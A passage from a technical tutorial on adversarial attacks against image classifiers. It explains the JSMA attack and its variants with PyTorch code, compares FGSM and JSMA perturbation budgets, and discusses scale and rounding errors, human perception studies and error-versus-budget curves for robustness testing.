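In practice very few single features satisfy both conditions. Papernot and colleagues therefore score pairs, adding the two features' values of α and of β before applying the same test. One feature can then make up for a small flaw in the other, as in their example:

| | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature p | 5 | 0.1 | 0, because the other classes rise |
| Feature q | −0.5 | −6 | 0, because the target falls |
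| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55 |

Larger groups would relax the test further, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. Choosing pixels in pairs can also change more of them than necessary. In the four-pixel example, the best pairs are (1, 3) and (1, 4), which both score 2, and each includes one unnecessary pixel.

### The attack step by step

The attacker sets the maximum distortion Υ (the percentage of features that may be changed) and the change θ made to each chosen feature. Each round changes two of the n features, so the attack can run for at most ⌊nΥ/200⌋ rounds. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, Υ = 14.5% gives a limit of 56 rounds.

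1. List the features that can still move. Papernot and colleagues start with all of them, but leaving out features already at their maximum avoids wasted rounds.
2. Calculate the Jacobian at the current image, which after the first round is no longer the original.
3. Add up α and β for every pair of listed features. Discard pairs unless α is positive and β is negative, then take the pair with the largest value of −αβ.
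4. Add θ to both features and clip them to the valid range.
5. Remove from the list any feature that has reached 0 or 1.
6. Classify the image. Stop if the label is t, if the rounds have run out, or if no usable pair remains. Otherwise return to step 2.

With θ = +1, the attack sets each chosen pixel to white and removes it from the list, so it never revisits a choice, even a bad one. The following code runs the increasing version on one image. The argument `logits` is a function that applies any normalisation itself and returns raw scores. The classifier should be in evaluation mode.

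```python
def jsma(logits, image, target, distortion, theta=1.0):
    x = image.detach().clone().flatten()              # values from 0 to 1
    free = x < 1                                      # features that can rise
    for _ in range(int(distortion * x.numel() / 2)):  # distortion as a fraction
        v = x.clone().requires_grad_(True)
        z = logits(v.view(1, *image.shape))[0]
        if z.argmax().item() == target:
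            break
        a = torch.autograd.grad(z[target], v, retain_graph=True)[0]
        b = torch.autograd.grad(z.sum() - z[target], v)[0]
        A, B = a[:, None] + a, b[:, None] + b         # sums for every pair
        score = -A * B
        score[(A <= 0) | (B >= 0) | ~free | ~free[:, None]] = 0
        score.fill_diagonal_(0)
        if score.max() <= 0:
            break
        pair = list(divmod(score.argmax().item(), x.numel()))
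        x[pair] = (x[pair] + theta).clamp(0, 1)
        free = x < 1
    return x.view_as(image)
```

The code computes α and β with two backward passes, however many classes there are, without building the full Jacobian. This works because the sum of several outputs' derivatives equals the derivative of their sum.

A θ below 1 lets the attack choose the same pixel several times, so you can't work out how many pixels changed from the number of rounds. Papernot and colleagues chose +1 because smaller values altered more features. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018), Wiyatno and Xu tested their own variant of the attack on MNIST. Replacing full steps with steps of 0.1 and capping each pixel's total change at 0.5 raised the average number of changed pixels from 14.9 to 31.5 but reduced the L2 length from 3.04 to 1.71.

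### Logits or probabilities

Papernot and colleagues write their formulas in terms of the network's output probabilities, but their experiments use the logits. Because probabilities add up to 1, any rise in the target's probability is matched by an equal total fall in the others, so β = −α for every feature. The condition on the other classes then holds whenever the condition on the target does, and the score is just α². With logits, α and β can vary independently.

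Using probabilities also makes the pair search unnecessary. A pair's score is the square of the sum of its two derivatives, so the best pair is always the two features with the largest derivatives, and sorting a single list finds them.

Papernot and colleagues give a different reason for using logits, which is that softmax produces extreme derivative values and so makes the map less accurate. Later measurements of the average L0 change only partly support them:

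| Test | Dataset | Target class | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | random | 56 | 45 |
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | hardest | 180 | 100 |
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10 | random | 58 | 110 |
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10 | hardest | 150 | 240 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | MNIST | easiest | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | CIFAR-10 | easiest | 42.2 | 15.5 |

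Probabilities work better than logits on MNIST in both tests, but the two tests give conflicting results on CIFAR-10. One plausible reason probabilities do well is that they give little weight to unlikely classes. Ranking features by the derivative of $p_t$ is the same as ranking them by $\partial z_t/\partial x_i - \sum_k p_k\,\partial z_k/\partial x_i$, which weights each class's derivative in the sum by its probability, whereas the logit version counts all classes equally.

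Logits are the safer choice for a test because they work much better when the network's probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that their derivatives vanish. Defensive distillation, a training method once proposed as a defence, has this effect. On MNIST networks trained that way, Wiyatno and Xu's attacks succeeded on 0.1% of images using probabilities and 100% using logits.

### The LeNet experiment

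Papernot and colleagues attacked a network based on LeNet, an early convolutional design for reading digits, which classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. In a first trial, they took one image of each digit, set no limit on distortion and targeted each of the nine other classes. All 90 attempts succeeded, whether they brightened or darkened pixels.

The main experiment used 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets, again with nine targets per image, for a total of 270,000 attempts. θ was +1, and the distortion limit Υ was 14.5% because a higher limit hardly raised the success rate. The attack reached the target class in 97.10% of attempts and took less than a second for each. Successful examples had an average distortion of 4.02%, or about 32 of the 784 pixels. The average rises to 4.44% when it includes the failures, which had all reached the distortion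 limit. The success rate was 97.05% on both the training and test images, so the attack doesn't depend on the network being unfamiliar with an image.

Darkening pixels worked much less well at scale, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts with an average distortion of 3.62%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink removes information the network needs to recognise the new class. Another, simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves the attack few pixels to darken. The first trial's perfect score did not reveal this weakness because the trial used only ten images and allowed unlimited distortion.

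JSMA can give quite different results on another version of LeNet. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran it with the same Υ and θ on their own version and reached the target in 87.34% of attempts on test images, changing 44.6 pixels on average. They attribute the lower success rate to their network's higher accuracy, and the rate rose to 96.7% on a second, less accurate network. But test accuracy doesn't match the results well. The original network's 99.41% is much closer to the first network's 99.49% than to the second's 98.94%, even though the attack succeeded about as often on the original as on the second. Training accuracy fits better, at 98.93% for the original, 99.34% for the second network and 99.98% for the first, though three networks are too few to settle the question. The 97% success rate describes one attack on one network,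 so a lower rate on another network doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake.

### Hard and easy digits

Success depended on both the digit in the image and the class the attacker wanted. When the attack brightened pixels, images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to get classified as another digit, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. Among the target classes, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Successful attacks on the hard combinations also needed the most distortion.

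We would expect an attack that only adds ink to behave this way, because a 1 or a 7 has little ink and an 8 has a lot. Carlini and Wagner's results on their own MNIST network are consistent with this. The network labelled an entirely black image as a 1 and an entirely white one as an 8, and brightening pixels moves an image away from black and towards white. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that the hard combinations needed more distortion to leave the original class, but about the same further distortion as the others to reach the target.

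They also proposed a "hardness" score for each combination of source and target. To compute it, they ran the attack at nine values of Υ, from 0.3% to 38.3%, plotted average distortion against success rate, and took the area under the curve. The score is unreliable for combinations where the attack mostly fails, because the area covers only the success rates that the attack reached. If the attack never succeeded, the hardness would be zero, the same as for a combination that needed no distortion.

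The "adversarial distance" predicts difficulty with less computation because it doesn't require running the attack. It is the share of features, or of feature pairs in the paper's tests, that score zero on the first saliency map. In the four-pixel example with B as the target, four of the six pairs score zero, so the distance is 0.67. Averaged over 1,000 images, the distance broadly matched the hardness scores for the ten digits. A tester can use it to identify the combinations most likely to need a larger Υ.

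### The cost of comparing pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and the attack has to score them again in every round:

| Image | Features | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 4,717,056 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | about 11.3 billion |

Carlini and Wagner used ImageNet images of 299 × 299 pixels and estimated that the pair search would take 2³⁶ operations per round. Without the pair search, JSMA's success rate fell so sharply that they recorded JSMA as always failing on ImageNet. This result reflects the amount of computation JSMA needs, and isn't evidence that ImageNet classifiers resist changes to a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack, which starts with every pixel free to change and gradually freezes the ones that matter least, succeeded on ImageNet every time.

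Computers have become faster since 2016, but the standard implementations still run out of memory. In *FastJSMA*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) could not run JSMA on 224 × 224 images using a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Storing a four-byte score for each of the 11.3 billion pairs of features takes 45 GB. Scoring the pairs in blocks would reduce the memory needed but not the number of calculations. The version that uses probabilities avoids both problems because it only has to sort the features.

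### Variants that change the score

The sum β treats all the classes other than the target alike. Combey and colleagues give the example of an image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for the first three classes and zero for the rest, where the attacker wants the second. Only the first class stands in the way. The standard map nevertheless rewards a feature for lowering the logits of classes that already have no probability to lose. Their weighted JSMA multiplies each class's derivative by its probability:

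$$\beta_i^W = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

This comes from the derivative of the target's log-probability, which equals $(1-p_t)\,\alpha_i - \beta_i^W$. The second variant, Taylor JSMA, also multiplies each feature's derivatives by $1 - x_i$, the amount the feature can still increase. A pixel already at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, so raising it has little effect even if its derivative is large.

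They compared the three attacks on correctly classified test images, with nine targets each and at most 56 rounds:

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 |
| MNIST | Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.1 |
| MNIST | Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weighted JSMA | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Taylor JSMA | 96.96% | 37.5 |

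The last column probably understates the improvement, because it averages only successful examples and the better attacks succeed even on difficult images where plain JSMA fails. They also need fewer rounds. On 1,000 MNIST images attacked one at a time, JSMA took 3,964 seconds and Taylor JSMA took 2,797. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack still changed fewer features, about 25 on a small CIFAR-10 sample, but it took around an hour and a half for nine examples, compared with 100 seconds for either JSMA variant.

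### Variants that drop the target

Wiyatno and Xu adapted JSMA for untargeted attacks. Their non-targeted version tries to lower the output for the true class instead of raising the output for a chosen one, and it stops when the model predicts any wrong label. Maximal JSMA scores brightening and darkening every pair of pixels for every class, then makes the change with the highest score, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target class or a direction.

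That flexibility doesn't always reduce the number of changes. Using probabilities on undefended networks, Maximal JSMA changed an average of 14.1 pixels on MNIST, compared with 17.9 for targeted JSMA. On CIFAR-10, it changed 19.1 features, compared with 15.5 for targeted JSMA. The targeted figures count only the easiest class for each image, which an attacker would have to find by trying all nine incorrect classes. On 1,000 traffic-sign images, Combey and colleagues found that Maximal JSMA succeeded 98.44% of the time, compared with 91.35% for the simpler non-targeted version, but took about twice as long. Adding their probability weights to Maximal JSMA raised its success rate to 99.37% and cut the average number of changes from 19.0 to 15.5.

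FastJSMA, a recent variant from Gao and colleagues, replaces pair scoring with a combination of two loss gradients, one that mainly lowers the current class's score and one that raises the scores of the other classes. It changes the features with the largest combined values, and repeats this for a few likely wrong classes until the attack succeeds. With eight changes allowed per CIFAR-10 image, it fooled the network 43.98% of the time and took 0.34 milliseconds per image. Non-targeted JSMA reached 43.79% in 11.8 milliseconds, and a weighted version of JSMA reached 51.56% in 8.6 milliseconds. On ImageNet, where the other two could not run, FastJSMA succeeded on 54.89% of images with 196 changes. It is a reasonable choice for large images, but the weighted attack is stronger when it fits in memory.

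The saliency map may be the weakest part of JSMA. Sheatsley and colleagues broke well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks, 192 of which limit L0. To bring an MNIST network below 1% accuracy, their version of JSMA had to change 17% of the features, while the best combination needed 10%. JSMA ranked about 30th, and replacing or removing its saliency map almost always improved the attack. Their version is untargeted and changes one feature at a time, so the result doesn't apply directly to the original attack, which searches for pairs of features.

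### Settings in software libraries

Libraries usually call Υ "gamma" and give it as a fraction. torchattacks, a PyTorch library, uses θ = 1 and gamma = 0.1 by default, which allows 78 changes to an MNIST image, compared with 112 in the LeNet experiment. According to a comment in its code, JSMA cannot make a truly untargeted attack because it uses no loss function, but the non-targeted variants do so by changing the saliency map. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.jsma* also sets θ to 1 and increases features by default, but its limit is 1,000 iterations. With θ = 1, an MNIST image runs out of pixels to change before that, so the default does not limit distortion in practice.

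The TensorFlow version of CleverHans picks a wrong class at random if the user doesn't name a target. According to *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), this version keeps the original pair search.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox differs more from the published method. In *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*, the user HIT1180300227 noticed that the toolbox chooses features directly from the target's gradient, and a reply agreed that the code leaves out the terms for the other classes. The attack still cut the accuracy of that user's intrusion detector from 90% to 20%. For colour images, the toolbox's gamma counts features rather than pixels, according to the answer to Abhishek2271's question in *Gamma in JSMA attack*. A gamma of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image therefore allows about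 307 colour values to change, which could be spread over about 100 to 300 of its 1,024 pixels.

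## Setting the budget: what each limit allows and how to compare them

FGSM changes every feature with a nonzero derivative by the full ε, except where clipping reduces the change, even on images that need far less. With ε = 0.25, an image whose label would change at 0.05 is still perturbed by 0.25 per pixel. By contrast, JSMA stops as soon as it reaches the target class, so Υ is only an upper limit. Successful attacks in the LeNet experiment changed an average of 32 of the 112 pixels allowed. In the smaller trial that Papernot and colleagues ran without a limit, distortion in the 90 examples ranged from 0.26% (two pixels, a single round) to 13.78% (108 pixels).

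Doubling ε doubles every FGSM perturbation before clipping, because ε only multiplies the sign of the gradient at the original image, which stays the same. Raising Υ doesn't change the JSMA examples that had already succeeded, because the attack goes through the same rounds and stops at the same point. Only the runs that had reached the old limit continue. The average distortion therefore describes a typical JSMA example much better than Υ does.

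For a fair comparison of the two methods, FGSM needs a stopping rule too. After calculating the gradient once, the attacker tries ε = 1/255, 2/255 and so on, and keeps the first value that changes the label. Each try takes one forward pass. The search starts from the smallest ε because a label can change back at a larger ε, so a binary search could miss the first change.

### Converting between the measures

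If an attack changes k features by the same amount s, the perturbation's L∞ norm is s, its L0 norm is k and its L2 norm is s√k. Before clipping, FGSM changes all n features by ε, so its L2 norm is ε√n. JSMA changes k features by at most 1 each, so its L2 norm is at most √k, or about 5.7 for 32 pixels.

| Dataset | Features | ε | L2 before clipping | Full-range changes with the same L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
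| MNIST | 784 | 0.25 | 7.0 | 49 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 3 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 37 |

The last column gives ε²n, the number of features that JSMA could move from 0 to 1 for the same L2 length. This is a fraction ε² of all features, or 6.25% for ε = 0.25 and about 0.1% for ε = 8/255.

On MNIST, the two methods' perturbations have similar L2 lengths, 7.0 for FGSM with ε = 0.25 and at most 5.7 for a typical JSMA example. The sums of their absolute changes differ much more, at 196 for FGSM and at most 32 for JSMA. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Combey and colleagues, plain JSMA changed 46 colour values on average, which allows an L2 length of up to 6.8, about four times that of FGSM at ε = 8/255. Much of this difference between the datasets arises because ε on CIFAR-10 is conventionally about eight times lower than the 0.25 used here for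 MNIST.

The L2 norm of a perturbation also grows with image resolution. An ε of 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet crop, although each colour value changes by the same amount. Dividing the norm by √n, where n is the number of colour values in the image, removes this effect.

Clipping makes the actual perturbation shorter than ε√n. In the MNIST perturbations of Ismalej and colleagues, the average L2 length was 0.666 at ε = 8/255, where ε√n is 0.878, and 2.63 at ε = 32/255, where ε√n is 3.51. Both are about a quarter shorter. If a share f of the pixels changed by the full ε and the rest did not change, the length would be ε√(fn), and the measured length at 8/255 gives f = 57%. The sum of the absolute changes gives 58%, so nearly all the pixels changed either by the full ε or not at all. Black pixels make up about four fifths of MNIST, and clipping cancels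 any negative step on them, so if half of them get a negative step, about 40% of the image stays unchanged.

The same shortfall at ε = 0.25 would reduce FGSM's L2 length from its limit of 7.0 to about 5.2, which is below JSMA's upper limit of 5.7. JSMA also falls short of its limit, because some of the pixels it chooses are already grey. In Wiyatno and Xu's MNIST test, the perturbations changed an average of 14.9 pixels and had an average L2 length of 3.04, compared with a limit of about 3.86. Finding out which method makes the longer perturbation on MNIST therefore requires measuring the finished examples.

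### Where the usual values of ε come from

Goodfellow and colleagues based their choice of ε on the precision of the data. A classifier should not respond to a change too small for the sensor or file format to record, which for an 8-bit photograph means a change below 1/255. MNIST pixels record little more than "ink" or "no ink", so Goodfellow and colleagues expected a classifier to handle perturbations within a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in each direction. Tanay and Griffin call the use of L∞ on these grounds reasonable but arbitrary, because the visibility of a perturbation also depends on how many pixels change.

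The usual values today are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues used the first two in 2017 (writing the CIFAR-10 value as 8, on a scale of 0 to 255), and later work kept them for comparability. The ImageNet value is harder to trace to a single source, but RobustBench ranks ImageNet classifiers at 4/255, which helps keep it in use. The argument from precision doesn't support the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet value, because they allow changes of eight and four recordable steps respectively.

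These values are now mostly conventions. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) describe a single test at 8/255 as typical, but they test at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) covers 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 but takes its main results from 8/255. Using the conventional value makes a result comparable with published ones, and testing a range shows whether the conclusion depends on the value chosen.

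The hard upper limit on ε is 0.5, because at that budget an attacker can turn every pixel of every image mid-grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. MNIST's 0.3 is more than half that limit, but it is a lenient test in one respect. Rounding each input pixel to black or white undoes any change below 0.5 to a pure black or white pixel. This rounding gives no protection against JSMA with θ = +1, which turns black pixels fully white. A network that withstands ε = 0.3 on MNIST may therefore still be easy to fool by changing a few pixels.

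### Errors of scale

Mixing up the 0–255 and 0–1 scales changes the budget by a factor of 255. Passing ε = 8 to code that expects pixels from 0 to 1 turns nearly every pixel black or white, which is easy to notice. Passing 0.03 to code that expects 0 to 255 changes almost nothing, so the classifier looks robust. Some networks use other scales. The panda example's ε of 0.007 is one 8-bit step on its network's scale, but would be 1.8 steps on a scale of 0 to 1.

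Many networks take standardised inputs, meaning pixels minus a mean μ and divided by a standard deviation σ. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, defines the budget on raw pixels and then converts everything the attack uses:

$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{valid range} = \left[\frac{0-\mu}{\sigma},\ \frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\right].$$

For an attack with several steps, the step size also needs dividing by σ. With the MNIST constants from Inkawhich's tutorial, an ε of 0.3 becomes 0.97 and the valid range runs from −0.42 to 2.82.

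ImageNet channels have standard deviations of about 0.225, so applying a budget of 4/255 to standardised images without converting it changes the actual pixels by only 0.9/255. Forgetting to convert the clipping range can instead make the perturbation too large. Clipping a standardised MNIST image to between 0 and 1 turns its white pixels into a grey of 0.44, a change of 0.56 however small the budget is.

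An attack that runs in several rounds can also exceed its budget if it measures each round's change from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found this error in a published attack on a defence that Fort had co-designed. Each round of PGD stayed within 8/255 of its own starting image, but when Fort reran the code, the largest change from the original was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The default of 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255, more than enough to turn every image the same grey. The attack's authors acknowledged the mistake.

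With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, compared with the near-zero accuracy reported for the original attack. However, Fort tested a stronger version of the defence, so the error may not explain the whole difference.

Measuring the finished examples against the original images catches all of these mistakes. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* does this, reporting the largest L∞ change in each experiment (exactly 8/255) and averages just below it. The following function takes batches of images with pixels from 0 to 1 and also rounds them to 8 bits:

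```python
def measure(original, altered):
    steps = (255 * altered).round() - (255 * original).round()
    steps = steps.flatten(1)
    linf = steps.abs().amax(1)        # in 8-bit steps
    l2 = steps.norm(dim=1) / 255      # on the 0-1 scale
    l0 = (steps != 0).sum(1)          # features, not pixels
    return linf, l2, l0
```

### Rounding to 8 bits

An 8-bit file stores pixel values in whole steps of 1/255, so saving the altered image rounds each change to the nearest whole number of steps. A change of less than half a step disappears. Rounding can also push a change over the limit. For example, an ε of 0.25 is 63.75 steps, which rounds up to 64. Choosing ε as a whole number divided by 255 avoids both problems for FGSM. JSMA with θ = +1 or −1 sets pixels to pure white or black, which the file stores exactly.

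Rounding matters most for attacks that search for very small changes. Carlini and Wagner say it rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, but they could not ignore it for their own attacks. They round every example before counting it as a success, and if rounding makes one fail, they search nearby images with whole-number pixel values for a replacement. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) analyses 35 attack methods, tests 20 open-source tools, and warns that rounding can make both targeted and untargeted attacks fail.

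Some of the budgets Ma tests are too small to store in an 8-bit file. The networks use charts drawn as 256 × 256 grey images to predict whether the price of gold will rise or fall, and the budgets range from 0.25/255 to 1/255. Ma scores the networks by the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for chance and −1 for predictions that are always wrong. PGD at 0.25/255 lowered one network's score from 0.08, barely better than chance, to −1.00. Saving those altered images as 8-bit files would restore the originals exactly, so the result applies only to an attacker who can write directly to the network's input.

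### Whether people can still name the image

An adversarial example should still show what the original image showed. If the perturbation has actually turned a 3 into an 8, the classifier is right to call it an 8. Papernot and colleagues tested this with 349 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw three images at a time and were asked whether each was a digit and, if so, which one.

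People correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with less than 14.29% distortion, and 71% of those with more. In a separate experiment that varied θ, they did as well as on unaltered digits when θ was between −0.7 and +0.7, and slightly worse, at about 90%, when θ was −1 or +1. A tester who needs readable digits can therefore use a θ closer to zero, though the attack then changes more pixels.

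The 14.29% threshold equals 112 of 784 pixels, the most the attack could change at Υ = 14.5%, so it may not mark a natural break in perception. The result for images below the threshold covers those with anywhere from two to 112 changed pixels, so it does not describe images close to the limit.

The reported group sizes of 74, 184 and 203 also sum to 461, not the stated 349, so some people probably took part in more than one of the three experiments. Many must have completed several sets of three, because 184 participants judged 1,707 images and 203 judged 5,355. Repeated answers from the same people make the percentages less precise than the image counts suggest.

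Distances between real digits also help in judging a budget. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the closest MNIST images from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. A 3 and a 7 differed in only 63 pixels, with an L2 distance of 4.86, and a 7 and a 9 were only 3.21 apart in L2. An L2 limit of 7.0, the length of an FGSM perturbation at 0.25, would therefore let an attacker replace one real digit with another. JSMA's limit of 112 pixels would also allow the change from the 3 to the 7, although the attack changes only 32 pixels on average. The L∞ distance in both pairs was close to 1, so a limit of 0.25 or 0.3 rules out these swaps. Goodfellow concludes that some norms are better than others at guaranteeing that the true label still applies, and that L∞ is the best in this example.

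Even the L∞ limit may not always preserve the label on small photographs. Fort showed a lecture audience two images, one of a house and one of the sea, each altered by at most 8/255, and gave them a short list of possible classes. Most people called the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the attacked model did. Because the images were selected and the audience had few classes to choose from, the results show only that such cases exist.

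### Whether people notice the change

Papernot and colleagues asked people only to name the digit, which does not test their conclusion that people cannot perceive the perturbation. White specks on a black background can be obvious without making a 4 hard to read. Participants in three recent studies answered questions about the alteration itself.

Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each one was altered. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) used 30 pairs of face photographs at each budget and asked volunteers to identify the altered one in each pair. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) asked people to label each of 50 images, half of which were altered.

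| Study | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, altered images spotted | over 50% | over 80% | not tested |
| Face pairs, correct answers | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| Mixed set, altered images spotted | not tested | 27% | 42% |

The results at 8/255 range from 27% to over 80%, partly because the tasks differed. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants examples of altered and unaltered images, and their survey then showed each bird in one clean and four altered versions, which made comparison easier. A habit of answering "yes" would have raised the score, since four fifths of the images were altered, but it can't explain the result at 8/255 because participants nearly always missed the changes at 1/255. A claim that an 8/255 perturbation is "imperceptible" needs evidence from the images in question.

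How visible a perturbation is also depends on the attack. *Pushing the Frontier* compared four attacks at 16/255 by asking people to pick the 20 most altered images out of 40. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 images were altered, so these figures rank the attacks by visibility but do not measure how often people would notice the alterations.

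This fits the argument in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) that two images can be far apart in an Lp norm and still look alike, or close and look different. The Lp norms include L2, L∞ and, by convention, L0. Cropping two pixels from the edge of a photograph and stretching it back moves it far from the original in such a norm, because pixel values change throughout the image, but the change is hard to see.

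Researchers increasingly report perceptual measures next to the norm. LPIPS compares two images by their features inside a neural network and is 0 for identical images. SSIM compares their local structure and is 1 for identical images. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence*, the perturbations at 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.074 for the two-pixel crop and 0.006 for saving the image as a high-quality JPEG. The paper calls the perturbation small but makes no claim that it is invisible. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports how both measures worsen with the budget:

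| ε | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

LPIPS can also differ widely at the same ε. *VeilLens* (2026) compared two attacks at 8/255 and found that one, which changed 99.3% of the pixels, had 7.7 times the LPIPS of the other, which changed 61.3%. It attributes the difference to the number of pixels changed. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because changing 1.6 times as many pixels by the full ε would increase the L2 length by only 27%. The pattern of the changes probably matters too. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, so its examples are likely to be among the more visible at any given ε.

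### Data that are not images

For images, a norm approximates how noticeable a change is to a person. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) points out that this reasoning doesn't apply to other kinds of data, where the limit should depend on what the attacker can do and is trying to achieve. A small perturbation can also produce an input that could not exist.

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier trained on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps. Each feature is 1 if the app has some property, such as a particular permission, and 0 otherwise. FGSM with ε = 0.6 turns a 0 into 0.6 or a 1 into 0.4, values that no app can have. One line of code that checks for values other than 0 and 1 can detect these examples, however small ε is. At ε = 1, the values are valid again after clipping, but the sign of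 the gradient determines every feature with a nonzero derivative, so almost nothing of the original app remains.

JSMA suits binary features much better, because θ = +1 or −1 switches a feature on or off. Grosse and colleagues' JSMA examples changed only two of 955 features on average. L0 works as a budget here because it counts the switched features, while L∞ is useless because it is 1 for any valid change. Even if every feature stays at 0 or 1, the modified app may not work. Adding an unused permission is usually harmless, but removing a function that the malware needs would disable it. Grosse and colleagues let the attack change any feature to test their detector against a stronger attacker, so some of their examples may not correspond to working malware.

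Features in a table of measurements often have different units, so a single ε could be trivial for a patient's age in years and impossible for a concentration in the blood. Grosse and colleagues also used a medical dataset with five microRNA measurements, whose averages and variances differ, and made each change depend on the feature's variance. One simple way to do this is to allow each feature ε times its standard deviation, which is equivalent to running FGSM on standardised inputs. The same scaling accidentally weakens attacks on images, but it makes sense here because the features have no common scale. The percentage of features changed also depends on how many features there are. JSMA changed three microRNA features on average, which is 60% distortion, while three pixels of an MNIST image would be 0.4%.

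For network traffic, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* keeps each feature of the altered input, such as a connection's packet rate, within the range of values observed for a class. These ranges can still allow impossible combinations, so they need to be used with rules about which values can occur together.

The problem remains when data is turned into an image. One of Ma's two chart types draws a 15 × 15 grid of market indicators at 256 × 256 pixels, so each indicator value fills a block about 17 pixels wide. A pixel attack can give different values to pixels within the same block, which no set of indicators would produce. Ma describes the attacks as a stress test of the chart format and the network, not as something a real trader could do to the market.

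## Judging an attack run: error rate against budget, and failures that look like robustness

If an attack at a single budget produces a low error rate, either the classifier resists the attack or the attack missed errors it could have found. Running the attack at many budgets and plotting error rate against budget often shows which.

### Drawing the curve

An error curve plots the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, on the vertical axis, against the budget, on the horizontal axis, using the same inputs at every budget. It starts at a budget of zero, where the error is the classifier's ordinary error. For images, ε need not go beyond its hard limit of 0.5. Most of the tested values should lie near zero, where undefended networks lose most of their accuracy.

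The worst-case error never falls as the budget grows, because any perturbation that fits within ε = 0.1 also fits within 0.2. But FGSM's error can fall, because FGSM tries only one perturbation per image at each ε. It therefore helps to also plot the cumulative share of inputs that FGSM has fooled the classifier on at each ε or any smaller one. Where this curve is above FGSM's error curve, some inputs fooled the classifier after a small step but not after a larger one.

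The function below computes both curves. The argument `sign` is the sign of the loss gradient at the original images, so it is the same for every ε. The argument `logits` applies any normalisation itself.

```python
@torch.no_grad()
def error_curves(logits, pixels, labels, sign, budgets):
    fooled = torch.zeros_like(labels, dtype=torch.bool)
    exact, cumulative = [], []
    for eps in sorted(budgets):                  # include 0
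        altered = (pixels + eps * sign).clamp(0, 1)
        wrong = logits(altered).argmax(1) != labels
        fooled |= wrong
        exact.append(wrong.float().mean().item())
        cumulative.append(fooled.float().mean().item())
    return exact, cumulative
```

JSMA needs only one run, at the largest Υ of interest, to plot success rate against Υ, provided the run records the distortion at which each attempt succeeded. The success rate at any smaller Υ is the share of attempts that succeeded at or below that distortion. This curve can't fall as Υ grows, but it does level off, as it did near the 14.5% cap in the LeNet experiment, where the success rate was 97.10%. The plateau doesn't prove that the remaining images are robust, because a few bad early choices can leave JSMA with no usable pair of pixels.

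### Why FGSM's curve flattens or turns back

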